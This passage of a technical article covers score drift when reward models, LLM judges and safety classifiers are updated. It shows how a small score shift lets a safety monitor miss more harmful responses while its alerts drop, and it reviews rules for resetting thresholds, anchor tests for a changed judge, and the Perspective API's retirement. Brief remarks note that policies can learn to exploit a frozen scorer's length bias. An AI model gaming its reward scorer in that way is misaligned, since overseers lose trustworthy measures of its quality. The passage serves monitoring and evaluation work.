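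|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | same | same | same | same | can change |
| Sampling until a score exceeds a fixed cutoff | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Stopping at a set distance below the prompt's 99th percentile | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Stopping at a set percentile of the prompt's scores, if known exactly | same | same | same | same | can change |
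| Keeping all responses above a fixed cutoff | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Keeping the top 30% of a pool scored by one version | same | can change | same | same | can change |
| Best policy under a fixed penalty | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
| GRPO advantages with one reward | same | same | same | can change | can change |
| GRPO advantages with a weighted sum | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
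| GDPO advantages with a weighted sum | same | same | same | can change | can change |

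## Fixed thresholds in safety monitors

A safety monitor blocks a response, sends it to a person or a stronger model, or flags the user's account when the response's harm score reaches a fixed threshold. Some monitors have two thresholds, with doubtful cases between them. A safety reward model gives safer responses higher scores, so a system that uses one acts when the score is low instead. Meta used such a cutoff when it trained Llama 2.

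Recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Alert volume is the total number of flagged responses, which determines how much work reviewers have. If $N$ responses arrive in a day and a share $\pi$ of them is harmful, then

$$\text{alerts} = N\,\big[\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false-alarm rate}\big].$$

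A team sees the alert volume every day, but to measure recall, it has to look for harmful responses among those the monitor let through.

### How a small shift weakens a monitor

Suppose the scores of harmless responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, those of harmful responses have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms and 75% recall. If a new version turns every score $s$ into $as+b$ and the threshold $t$ stays where it was, the rates become

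$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3a+b-t}{a}\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-t}{a}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table applies these formulas to a monitor that checks 100,000 responses a day, 100 of them harmful.

| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are correct | Harmful responses missed per day |
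|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 75% | 1.0% | 1,064 | 7% | 25 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 57% | 0.2% | 289 | 20% | 43 |
| All scores halved | 5% | 0.0002% | 5 | 97% | 95 |

All three versions rank responses equally well, with a random harmful response outscoring a random harmless one about 98% of the time. But after the 0.5-point drop, the monitor misses 43 harmful responses a day instead of 25. Reviewers also see 73% fewer alerts, and a larger share of them is correct, so a team that judged the update by its alerts would call it an improvement.

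An upward shift is easier to notice. If the new version raised all scores by 0.5, recall would rise to 88%, but alerts would more than triple to about 3,450 a day, and reviewers would complain.

As with data filters, moving the threshold from $t$ to $at+b$ corrects for such a change. The new threshold is 1.83 after the 0.5-point drop and 1.165 after the halving. A team can estimate $a$ and $b$ by linking the two versions, which means scoring the same responses with both.

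A shift of half a standard deviation is realistic for an LLM judge, as Zhang and Yang's measurements showed. Classifiers can shift too, for instance when the mix of their training data changes. If $p$ is the probability that a text is harmful, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{harmless})},$$

where $\pi$ is now the share of harmful examples in the training data. Raising that share from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. A text that a well-trained old version scored at 0.5 then gets 0.9 from the new one, and a threshold of 0.8 starts to flag it.

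### OpenAI's warning about moderation scores

OpenAI runs a moderation service that scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, such as harassment and violence. Each result also includes a yes-or-no flag, but teams can set their own thresholds on the scores instead. OpenAI suggests using the results to filter content, send requests for review or intervene with accounts. It plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that "custom policies that rely on `category_scores` may need recalibration over time."

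The warning appeared in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide when its code examples used GPT-5.6. It remains in the current guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra.

A team's exposure to model changes depends on the model name in its requests. `omni-moderation-latest` is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model. `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` is a dated snapshot, which OpenAI offers so that performance and behaviour stay the same. OpenAI lists only one dated snapshot for this model, so the alias may have pointed to the same model since 2024.

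OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new model as more accurate than the one it replaced, especially in languages other than English. An improvement concentrated in some languages is unlikely to shift all scores equally, so a single correction to a threshold might not have suited every language.

A team that uses the alias may not see the next change in its logs, because the same name could appear before and after an upgrade. OpenAI defines the `model` field in each result as the model that generated it, but the sample result in the guide shows only the alias there. Requesting the dated snapshot avoids this problem, and rescoring a fixed set of texts at intervals would reveal a change under either name.

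### The Jev update, which changed little

Some updates leave a threshold usable. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested two versions of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text, so it works much like a classifier. The researchers asked it whether a response contained harmful content and defined its confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. When confidence was below a threshold, a stronger LLM judge could take over.

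The threshold was 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident answers were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. A response with $p$ below 0.07 therefore passed without a further check. On WildGuardTest, a set of responses with human safety labels, version 1.13.0 let 30 of 267 harmful responses through this way.

When version 1.14.0 came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items, which cost 14 cents. The old and new versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The number of harmful responses that passed with high confidence went from 30 to 29. At the old threshold of 0.93, the accuracy of confident answers rose from 95.9% to 97.3%, so the threshold still met the criterion.

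Reapplying the selection rule would have moved the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 labelled responses. More responses would then have skipped the stronger judge, although Jev had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing a new threshold only when the old one no longer meets the criterion.

Brom and Weigang (2026) got a similar result on a task unrelated to safety. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, they had both versions of Jev choose which of five intentions a user's request expressed. The versions agreed on 98.6% of requests in Portuguese and 99.1% in English. When the researchers asked the same question three times, Jev's decision stayed the same for 99.3% of requests, so much of the small difference between versions may be ordinary variation between runs.

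One likely reason for the stability is that Jev returns probabilities and TypeSafe names calibration as a training goal, so the scores are meant to match how often the predicted outcome occurs. However, this evidence covers only one update between neighbouring releases. Switching to a different model would have required a new threshold. The same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.99 for WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and using that threshold with Jev would have sent 63% of the WildGuardTest responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%.

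### Three rules for resetting a threshold

When the old threshold no longer works, a team can choose a new one that keeps the alert rate constant, keeps recall constant on labelled cases, or satisfies a statistical guarantee. If the new version has only shifted or stretched the scores, the first two rules give the right threshold, provided there is enough representative data. They give very different results when the new version is worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

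Suppose that in the earlier example the mean score of harmful responses falls from 3 to 2, while harmless responses score as before.

| Rule | New threshold | Recall | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the threshold alone | 2.33 | 37% | 1,026 |
| Hold the alert rate | 2.32 | 38% | 1,064 |
| Hold recall at 75% | 1.33 | 75% | 9,242 |
| Guarantee at least 75% recall, using 100 labelled cases | 1.05 | about 83% | about 14,850 |

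#### Holding the alert rate

To keep the alert rate constant, a team scores recent traffic with the new version of the reward model and sets the threshold so that the same share of responses triggers an alert as before. This needs no labels and keeps the reviewers' workload steady.

When harmful responses are rare, holding the alert rate constant in effect holds only the false-alarm rate constant, because nearly all alerts are false alarms (93% in the example). Recall can fall by half, as in the table, while the alert rate hardly changes.

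If the share of harmful traffic changes, holding the alert rate fixed moves the threshold the wrong way. Suppose harmful responses become ten times as common, at 1,000 a day, and the scorer still works as it did at first. With the threshold at 2.33, alerts would rise to about 1,730. Returning to 1,064 alerts means raising the threshold to 2.63, which cuts recall from 75% to 64% when there are more harmful responses to catch. A team can avoid this by scoring one batch of traffic with both versions of the scorer and matching their alert rates on that batch, because the harmful share is then the same for both.

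#### Holding recall on labelled cases

A team can instead collect responses that people have labelled as harmful and set the threshold so that the new version flags the same share of them as the old one did. This preserves the detection rate, which matters most in a safety monitor, but doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. With the weaker scorer in the table, reviewers would get nearly nine times as many alerts.

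When harmful responses are rare, reviewers must label many responses to measure a monitor's recall. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 100,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. A recall of 75% measured on those 100 would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With only 20 harmful responses, the margin would be about 19 points.

Teams often use past alerts as labelled cases because reviewers have already read them, but this biases the sample. These cases all scored above the old threshold, so the old version's recall on them is 100%, whatever its actual recall. If the old threshold caught 75% of all true cases, and a team set the new threshold to catch 75% of these cases, actual recall would fall to 75% of 75%, or 56%, assuming both versions rank cases in the same order.

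A change in the share of harmful traffic does not by itself affect recall, since the rule uses only harmful cases. If harmful responses became ten times as common, though, misses would rise from 25 to about 250 a day. The rule fails when the kinds of harm change as well. If half of the harmful responses were of a new kind and the monitor caught only a quarter of those, overall recall would be 50%, but recall measured on the old labelled cases would still be 75%.

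#### Holding a statistical guarantee

Both previous rules treat a measurement on a sample as if it were exact. Brom and Weigang study what happens when a team promises a certain accuracy on that basis. In their set-up, a model decides alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and sends every other case to a person. The team promises that at least a share $\alpha$ of the decisions the model makes alone will be correct.

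The simple approach is to choose the lowest threshold at which accuracy on a labelled sample reaches $\alpha$. This tends to select a threshold whose true accuracy is close to $\alpha$, so it falls short about half the time. A method called Learn then Test adds a safety margin. Starting from the highest threshold with enough data, it takes the $n$ items that the model would decide alone and the number $c$ that are correct, and computes

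$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\ge c\big),$$

the probability of at least $c$ correct answers if the true accuracy were only $\alpha$. If this is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the team tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. For at least 95% of calibration samples, the chosen threshold will then keep the promise.

To compare the two approaches, Brom and Weigang drew thousands of calibration samples from each of many labelled datasets, chose a threshold from each sample and checked it on the full dataset. The simple approach missed its target in clearly more than 5% of samples in 147 of 190 such evaluations, while Learn then Test did so in none. However, Learn then Test left more work for people, as the average number of decisions that Jev made alone fell from 659 to 478 per 1,000.

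Lee and colleagues' criterion for Jev is a simple estimate of this kind. With 97.3% accuracy on at most 100 items, the true accuracy could still be below 95%, so their check supports keeping the threshold but doesn't guarantee the accuracy. For a method closely related to Learn then Test, Brom and Weigang show that even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 58 confident items to support a guarantee of 95% accuracy, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%.

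A guarantee of accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, about 99.9% of the responses passed by a monitor that passes everything are harmless. The version with halved scores would meet a 99.9% guarantee even though it misses 95 of 100 harmful responses. A safety team should therefore guarantee recall, by applying the same test to harmful cases only. To guarantee 75% recall from 100 labelled harmful cases, the monitor would have to flag at least 83 of them. Flagging that many with the original scorer would roughly double the alerts, to about 2,100 a day. A guarantee of 95% recall would require at least 59 harmful cases with none missed.

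Both guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration sample, so changes in traffic can break either one. A guarantee of accuracy depends directly on how common harmful responses are. With the original scorer and threshold, 99.97% of passed responses are harmless, but if harmful responses become ten times as common, the figure drops to 99.74% and a guarantee of 99.9% fails. A guarantee of recall still holds when harmful responses become more or less common, but it can fail when the kinds of harm change.

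Small changes can be enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on requests in English, with a guarantee of 95% accuracy, and applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. The guarantee held in eight of them. In English, the decisions that Jev made alone were 96.2% accurate, a margin of 1.2 percentage points, and the guarantee failed in every language where Jev lost at least that much accuracy. It also failed in most of the conditions they tested with ordinary typing errors.

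### Choosing a threshold after retraining

Brom and Weigang also tested what happens to thresholds when a model changes during use. They fed streams of 9,000 user requests to Laya, an open-weight model that works like Jev, and changed the requests partway through. Some streams introduced topics missing from the training data, while in others certain labels swapped meaning. The target was 95% accuracy among the decisions Laya made alone, checked in windows of 500 requests.

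Retraining did not restore the promised accuracy. When the researchers retrained the model after every 3,000 requests and chose a new threshold with Learn then Test, accuracy was below target in 83% of the windows after new topics appeared and in 62% after labels swapped. When they left the model alone and chose a new threshold in every window, those figures fell to 37% and 21%, but people had to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, respectively. These were classification tasks with a target for accuracy, so the figures do not apply to recall in a safety monitor.

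The most useful results for a team that retrains its monitor concern the labels behind the new threshold. The researchers' own method retrained the model when a random audit suggested that accuracy had fallen, then chose a threshold from recent labels. It left even more windows below target, 86% and 93%. Part of the trouble was that retraining started late, but changing how the method chose thresholds also helped:

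- Choosing the threshold on labels that the retrained model had not learned from reduced the share of failing windows by 9 percentage points after new topics appeared. A model looks more accurate on its own training data, which makes a threshold chosen there too lenient.
- Correcting for the way the labels were collected reduced the share by 18 points after labels swapped. People had labelled every request that the model passed on to them but only 5% of those it decided alone, so the researchers gave each of the audited requests 20 times the weight.
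- Testing thresholds from the highest down and stopping at the first failure, instead of taking the lowest one that passed, reduced it by 22 points after labels swapped. This required 124 more labels per 1,000 requests.

Combining all three changes kept the gain for new topics but lost it for swapped labels, possibly because too few usable labels remained.

Labels from safety monitors are skewed in the same way, because reviewers mostly read alerts. Randomly auditing passed responses corrects the skew, but this is slow when harm is rare. In the original example, auditing 5% of passed responses means reading about 4,950 a day to find roughly one of the 25 harmful responses that the monitor misses.

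## Score averages tracked over time

Averaging over thousands of responses cancels much of the noise in individual scores, but not a shift that affects all of them. If a team plots its policy's average reward at each release and retrains the reward model between two releases, the difference between those two averages reflects changes in both the policy and the reward model.

### Splitting a change in the average

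Let $M(v,p)$ be the average score that version $v$ of a scorer gives to policy $p$'s responses to a fixed set of prompts. Then

$$M(2,2)-M(1,1) = \big[M(1,2)-M(1,1)\big] + \big[M(2,2)-M(1,2)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in average score due to the new policy, with version 1 scoring both policies. The second is the change due to the new scorer, with both versions scoring policy 2's responses. The chart shows only $M(1,1)$ and $M(2,2)$, so a reader can't tell how large either bracket is. Suppose the four averages are as follows.

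| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Version 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The average score on the chart falls from 2.0 to 1.4, although both versions score policy 2 higher than policy 1. Under version 1, the policy gained 0.6 points, and the change of scorer then lowered the average by 1.2. Under version 2, the policy gained 0.9, and the change of scorer lowered the average by 1.5. Both splits add up to −0.6, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

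The two splits differ here because version 2 changed the scale. It multiplies each old score by 1.5 and subtracts 2.5, which increases the policy's gain from 0.6 to 0.9. If version 2 had only added constants, even a different one for each prompt, the splits would have agreed, because both policies answer the same prompts and their averages would have shifted by the same amount.

A version that ranks responses differently can cause a worse disagreement. Suppose policy 2 writes longer answers, version 2 penalises padding, and $M(2,2)$ is therefore 0.3 instead of 1.4. The average score then rises by 0.6 under version 1 but falls by 0.2 under version 2. Deciding which version is right requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

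Much of a change in average score can come from the scorer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On the same essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks were 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4.6's were 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good classes would have recorded a decline equal to about three quarters of the standard deviation of human marks.

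Across five such replacements, the average shifted by 19 to 133 points, rising twice and falling three times. Checking each judge's correlation with human marks would not have revealed these shifts, because that correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges in the study, while their average marks differed by as much as 219 points.

### The Perspective API

The most fully documented case is the toxicity classifier behind the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. The classifier scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, and users could not choose which version they got. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored text that earlier researchers had scored.

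One study first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers use the prompts to test how often language models continue them with something toxic. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier, and the new ones from February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the label and 232 gained it.

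The newer classifier was probably better. The score for the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while scores for several prompts full of obscenities rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. But because scores moved in both directions, no single correction could have converted the old scores to the new ones.

#### Rankings and published results

HELM, a benchmark that regularly adds new language models, scored each model's text only once, when the model joined. The benchmark was less than six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023. Its main toxicity figure, the share of continuations classed as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places as others passed it, although its share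 stayed at 10.1%.

Published research results also changed. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, had been accepted at a conference only a couple of months earlier. One of its measures is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. On the same text, this average fell from the published 33.2% to 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop.

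The UDDIA paper also copied its results for competing methods from a 2021 paper, so it compared scores from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had before, and a method called DAPT looked less toxic.

Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, using the prompt scores published with the dataset. For text-curie-001, the fall from 10.7% to 9.0% came from rescoring the continuations while keeping the old prompt labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the share of toxic continuations for toxic prompts rose to 12.8%. The old group of toxic prompts included thousands that the new version scored as harmless, and these probably led to harmless continuations.

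#### The closure

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) lists 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. Jigsaw retrained the model without a full record of changes, so a paper's scores often can't be matched to a version.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help moving to a replacement. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw can use any version of the classifier to score a new policy or check an old result, so a chart based on Perspective scores must end then or restart on another scale.

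Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a replacement for Perspective can score the same texts to see how the two scales relate. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, and some texts from online platforms may no longer be accessible. Because the scores are a snapshot, they can't be used to recover the earlier versions of the classifier that older papers relied on.

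### Four remedies and their costs

A team that retrains its own reward model has more options if it plans ahead. The remedies supply different averages. In the last row, $C$ is a fixed set of responses.

| Remedy | Averages it supplies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored responses with the new version | $M(2,1)$ and $M(2,2)$ | Past points on the chart change |
| Run both versions on a new release | $M(1,2)$ and $M(2,2)$ | Twice the scoring, and the old version must still work |
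| Keep the old version as a frozen scorer | $M(1,1)$ and $M(1,2)$ | The scorer may become less accurate as policies change |
| Rescore a control set | $M(1,C)$ and $M(2,C)$ | The shift on $C$ may differ from the shift on the policy's responses |

Rescoring is usually cheap, but the team must have kept the responses. Li (2026) reports in *Who Drifted* that one call to a strong LLM judge costs about $0.0016, so scoring 5,000 responses from each of twelve releases would cost less than $100. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore released text every time they compare methods and to treat scores for unreleased text as outdated.

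Scoring the new release with both versions of the reward model separates the change in average score into a part due to the policy and a part due to the reward model, with the policy's improvement measured by version 1. Scoring the previous release with version 2 as well gives a second split, with the improvement measured by version 2. If the two splits differ widely, the two versions give very different estimates of how much the policy improved. When an outside provider controls the judge, the old version can become unavailable without warning, which makes these comparisons impossible. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it had marked the English ones.

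Rescoring a fixed control set is the easiest way to detect a change in scoring. For benchmarks like HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend doing this whenever a new model is added, and rescoring every earlier model if the control scores have changed. The set can be small because both versions of the reward model score the same items. The average shift over $m$ items has a standard error of $s_d/\sqrt{m}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between each item's two scores.

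In Sunkavalli's data, $s_d$ ranged from 47 to 104 points, so 20 essays gave a standard error of 11 to 23 points. That was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A trained reward model's scores normally don't vary between runs, so even one changed control score would show that something in the scoring system has changed.

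Subtracting the control set's shift from the chart may not correct it, because the shift may not apply to other responses, as Zhang and Yang found with their anchors. A control set also goes out of date, since responses from an old policy are weak evidence of how two versions score a new policy's style. To keep the set current, a team can add responses from each release while it still has both versions to score them with.

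These remedies all depend on good records. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the date on which they scored each model. Liu and colleagues recommend giving version numbers to thresholds, prompts and normalisation rules as well as to the reward model, because a change to any of them changes the reward. Hartmann and colleagues point to lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing tool, as a working example. Each of its tests has a version number, which contributors raise when a change makes new results incomparable with old ones.

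#### How a frozen scorer ages

A frozen scorer removes the second bracket of the decomposition, because the same version scores every release. But its scores may stop tracking quality as the responses change. Ackermann and colleagues showed this problem in reward models, and Singh and colleagues showed it in trained judges. A chart of its scores could then flatten because the scorer doesn't give better answers higher scores, or rise because the policy has learned to exploit the scorer.

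Two recent experiments found little decline in the reliability of reward scores during a training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated a judge on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. They then checked the rewards for 25,600 of the trained model's answers per run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, and the gap between the two stayed flat throughout training.

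*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested whether a frozen critic, a model that predicts if an answer will be correct, kept ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Its ranking ability showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. This result doesn't establish that score averages are comparable over time, because a scorer can keep ranking answers well while the level of its scores drifts. The paper also found that policies trained on a continuous version of the score lost their gains later in training, as they exploited the score's remaining length bias.

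Both experiments used tasks with checkable answers and followed policies through a single training run. Responses would change far more over a year of releases, perhaps with a new base model. A team can reduce the risk by never training policies on the scorer it uses for the chart, which removes the direct pressure to exploit that scorer, and by periodically comparing the scorer's results with new human ratings.

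### Separating a worse product from a changed judge

When a hosted judge changes without notice, a company that relies on it may see scores fall without knowing that there are two versions of the judge to compare. Li proposes a monitor to determine whether the product (the "system") or the judge caused the drop.

In Li's main setup, a cheap LLM judge scores every response and a strong one scores about 30% of them. The main monitor raises an alarm if quality falls on any combination of topic and criterion. Li adds 200 anchors, old responses that people have already rated. After every five new responses, the current strong judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ratings.

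#### How the anchor test works

Let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human rating, both between 0 and 1. Li rescales the gap to $g = (y-h+1)/2$ and records its average $q_0$ for the original judge. The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1, and after the $n$th anchor the total $K_n$ becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big[1+\lambda_n\,(q_0-g_n)\big],$$

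where $\lambda_n$, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor in brackets averages 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. With a second set of bets on the judge becoming more lenient, and five criteria to watch, there are ten bets. An alarm at 100 on any of them keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitor runs.

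For example, suppose the judge starts scoring every anchor exactly 0.15 lower than before, $\lambda$ is 1, and the original gap was the same for all anchors. Each anchor then multiplies the total by 1.075, so the total passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 new responses.

The common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as tests are repeated. On simulated streams where nothing changed, this procedure raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 3% on both for Li's anchor test.

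If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of responses after it, the verdict is "judge". If only the main monitor raises an alarm within that number of responses, the verdict is "system".

#### Results

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 responses in which something changed after the first 300. The two datasets were HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, a set of summaries with human ratings. The table gives the number of correct verdicts in 60 runs, with a waiting period of 300 responses.

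| What changed | Correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 58 | 58 |
| The product got worse | system | 41 | 56 |
| A more lenient model became the judge | judge | 60 | 50 |
| The judge received stricter instructions | judge | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter instructions and a worse product | judge | 53 | 60 |

Li describes the lenient change as a silent version update, but it was a switch between two differently named models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test never attributed this change to the product, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter instructions are a more useful check because they lowered scores and could trigger a false alarm about the product. The anchors still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all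 120 on TL;DR.

These results depend on having enough anchors. In another test, with a simulated harsher judge and a shorter waiting period, Li used 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 responses. The main monitor raised an alarm long before the anchor test did, and the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2. With 200 anchors and the stricter instructions, lengthening the wait from 50 to 300 responses also cut wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 from 29 to 10 in 120 runs.

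The full monitor costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and the anchors account for less than a third of that. A version that costs 21% as much as the strong judge misses most declines in the product. Neither figure includes the cost of human ratings for the anchors.

A "judge" verdict does not rule out a decline in the product's quality. In the last row of the table, the product had also got worse, but the rule is designed to return "judge" there too because the main alarm is no longer reliable. The team still has to rescore stored responses to find out whether quality fell. Li also notes that the test is weak when a judge changes on only one topic, and that people must rerate the anchors if their standards change.

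A team that trains its own reward model has less need for this test because it knows when the version changes and can rescore every anchor on the same day. The method is most useful with hosted judges, the only kind of scorer Li tested.

### Win rates between policies

One objection to all this is that teams should stop charting average scores and report win rates instead. A win rate is the share of prompts on which one policy's response beats another's:

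$$W(v) = P\big(r_v(x,y_2) > r_v(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two policies' responses to the same prompt $x$, and $r_v$ is version $v$'s score. Like best-of-n, a win rate depends only on the order of scores within each prompt, so offsets and changes of scale don't affect it. For preference-trained reward models, this is a real improvement on comparing averages.

But a win rate still depends on how each version of the reward model orders responses. Suppose policy 2 beats policy 1 on 60 of 100 prompts under version 1, and version 2 reverses the result on 20 prompts. If policy 2 had won 16 of those and lost four, its win rate falls to 48%, and it now appears worse than policy 1. If it had won ten and lost ten, its win rate stays at 60% even though a fifth of the results have changed. The win rate can't change by more than the share of pairs reversed, but replacing an LLM judge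 often reverses a substantial share.

The reversals are unlikely to split evenly between policies that differ in style. Yang and colleagues found that stronger LLM judges have less bias related to answer length, though they still have some. If policy 2 wins partly because it writes more, a judge with less of this bias will lower its win rate even though the policy hasn't changed.

Chaining win rates across successive policies can give wrong results even when each comparison uses a single version of the reward model. Suppose policy 2 writes longer answers than policy 1 and gets a 60% win rate from version 1, which scores long answers higher. The team then retrains the reward model, and version 2 scores short answers higher. Policy 3 writes exactly like policy 1 and beats policy 2 on 60% of prompts. On an Elo scale, like the one Anthropic has used to compare its policies, a 60% win rate is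 a lead of about 70 points. Adding the two leads would put policy 3 about 140 points above policy 1, even though the two are identical. If either version had scored all three policies, policies 1 and 3 would have tied.

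## Normalising scores and linking one version to another

A team that has retrained its reward model can rescale the new scores by normalising or linking. Normalising uses only one version's scores, for instance by subtracting their average. Linking uses responses that both versions have scored to estimate a function from the old scale to the new one. Papers often use "calibration" for either method, and also for matching a judge's scores to human ratings. A team that wants to carry over a cutoff from the old version needs linking, because normalising puts scores in a convenient range without relating them to the old ones.

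### Normalising with a reference set

OpenAI normalised reward scores in three ways in its early work on RLHF. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that responses from the starting policy had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged 0.

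All three start from a reference set $R$ of responses. If $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores, the 2019 variant is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

and the later two subtract $\mu_R$ without dividing. A normalised score of 1 then means "one standard deviation better than the average reference response", so the choice of $R$ determines what every score means. If a team replaces $R$ with responses from a stronger policy, the same answer gets a lower score although neither the answer nor the reward model has changed.

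The current policy's own output is the worst choice of $R$ for tracking progress. Suppose one unchanged reward model gives policy 1 an average score of 2.0 and policy 2 an average of 2.6, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the team normalises each policy's scores by their own mean, both policies average 0, and so will every later policy, however good. If it normalises both by policy 1's outputs, the averages are 0 and 0.6, which shows the improvement.

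Several other transforms are in use. Each one cancels certain differences between versions, provided that both versions use the same reference responses.

| Method | Normalised score | Differences that cancel out | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $r-\mu_R$ | one constant for all scores | the average of the reference set |
| Z-score | $(r-\mu_R)/\sigma_R$ | one constant and one positive factor | the average and spread of the reference set |
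| Quantile | $F_R(r)$, the share of the reference set that scores lower | any single increasing function | the whole distribution of the reference set |
| Centring by prompt | $r-\mu_x$ | a different constant for each prompt | the average reference response to that prompt |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ | a different constant for each prompt | the reference score for that prompt |

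Quantiles remove the most differences between reward model versions, but they lose information at the top of the range. With 1,000 reference responses, any response that beats them all gets a quantile of 1, so the score doesn't register any improvement beyond the best reference response. Centring scores by prompt removes prompt-dependent offsets along with any useful information in them, which made selection worse in the Poolwise study.

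*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zihao Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the log-sigmoid transform. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The transform flattens out for good responses, so raising a score from four points below the reference to two below adds 1.89 to the transformed score, but raising it from two above to four above adds only 0.11. A policy therefore gains more from improving bad responses than from pushing good ones to extreme scores. The transform does not cancel a change of scale, because doubling all scores also doubles their distance from the reference.

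Normalising both versions' scores against the same frozen responses $R$ also links the versions. Equal z-scores then identify matching points on the two scales, as in the simplest linking methods. If each version has its own reference set, equal z-scores needn't mean equal quality.

### Centring scores during training

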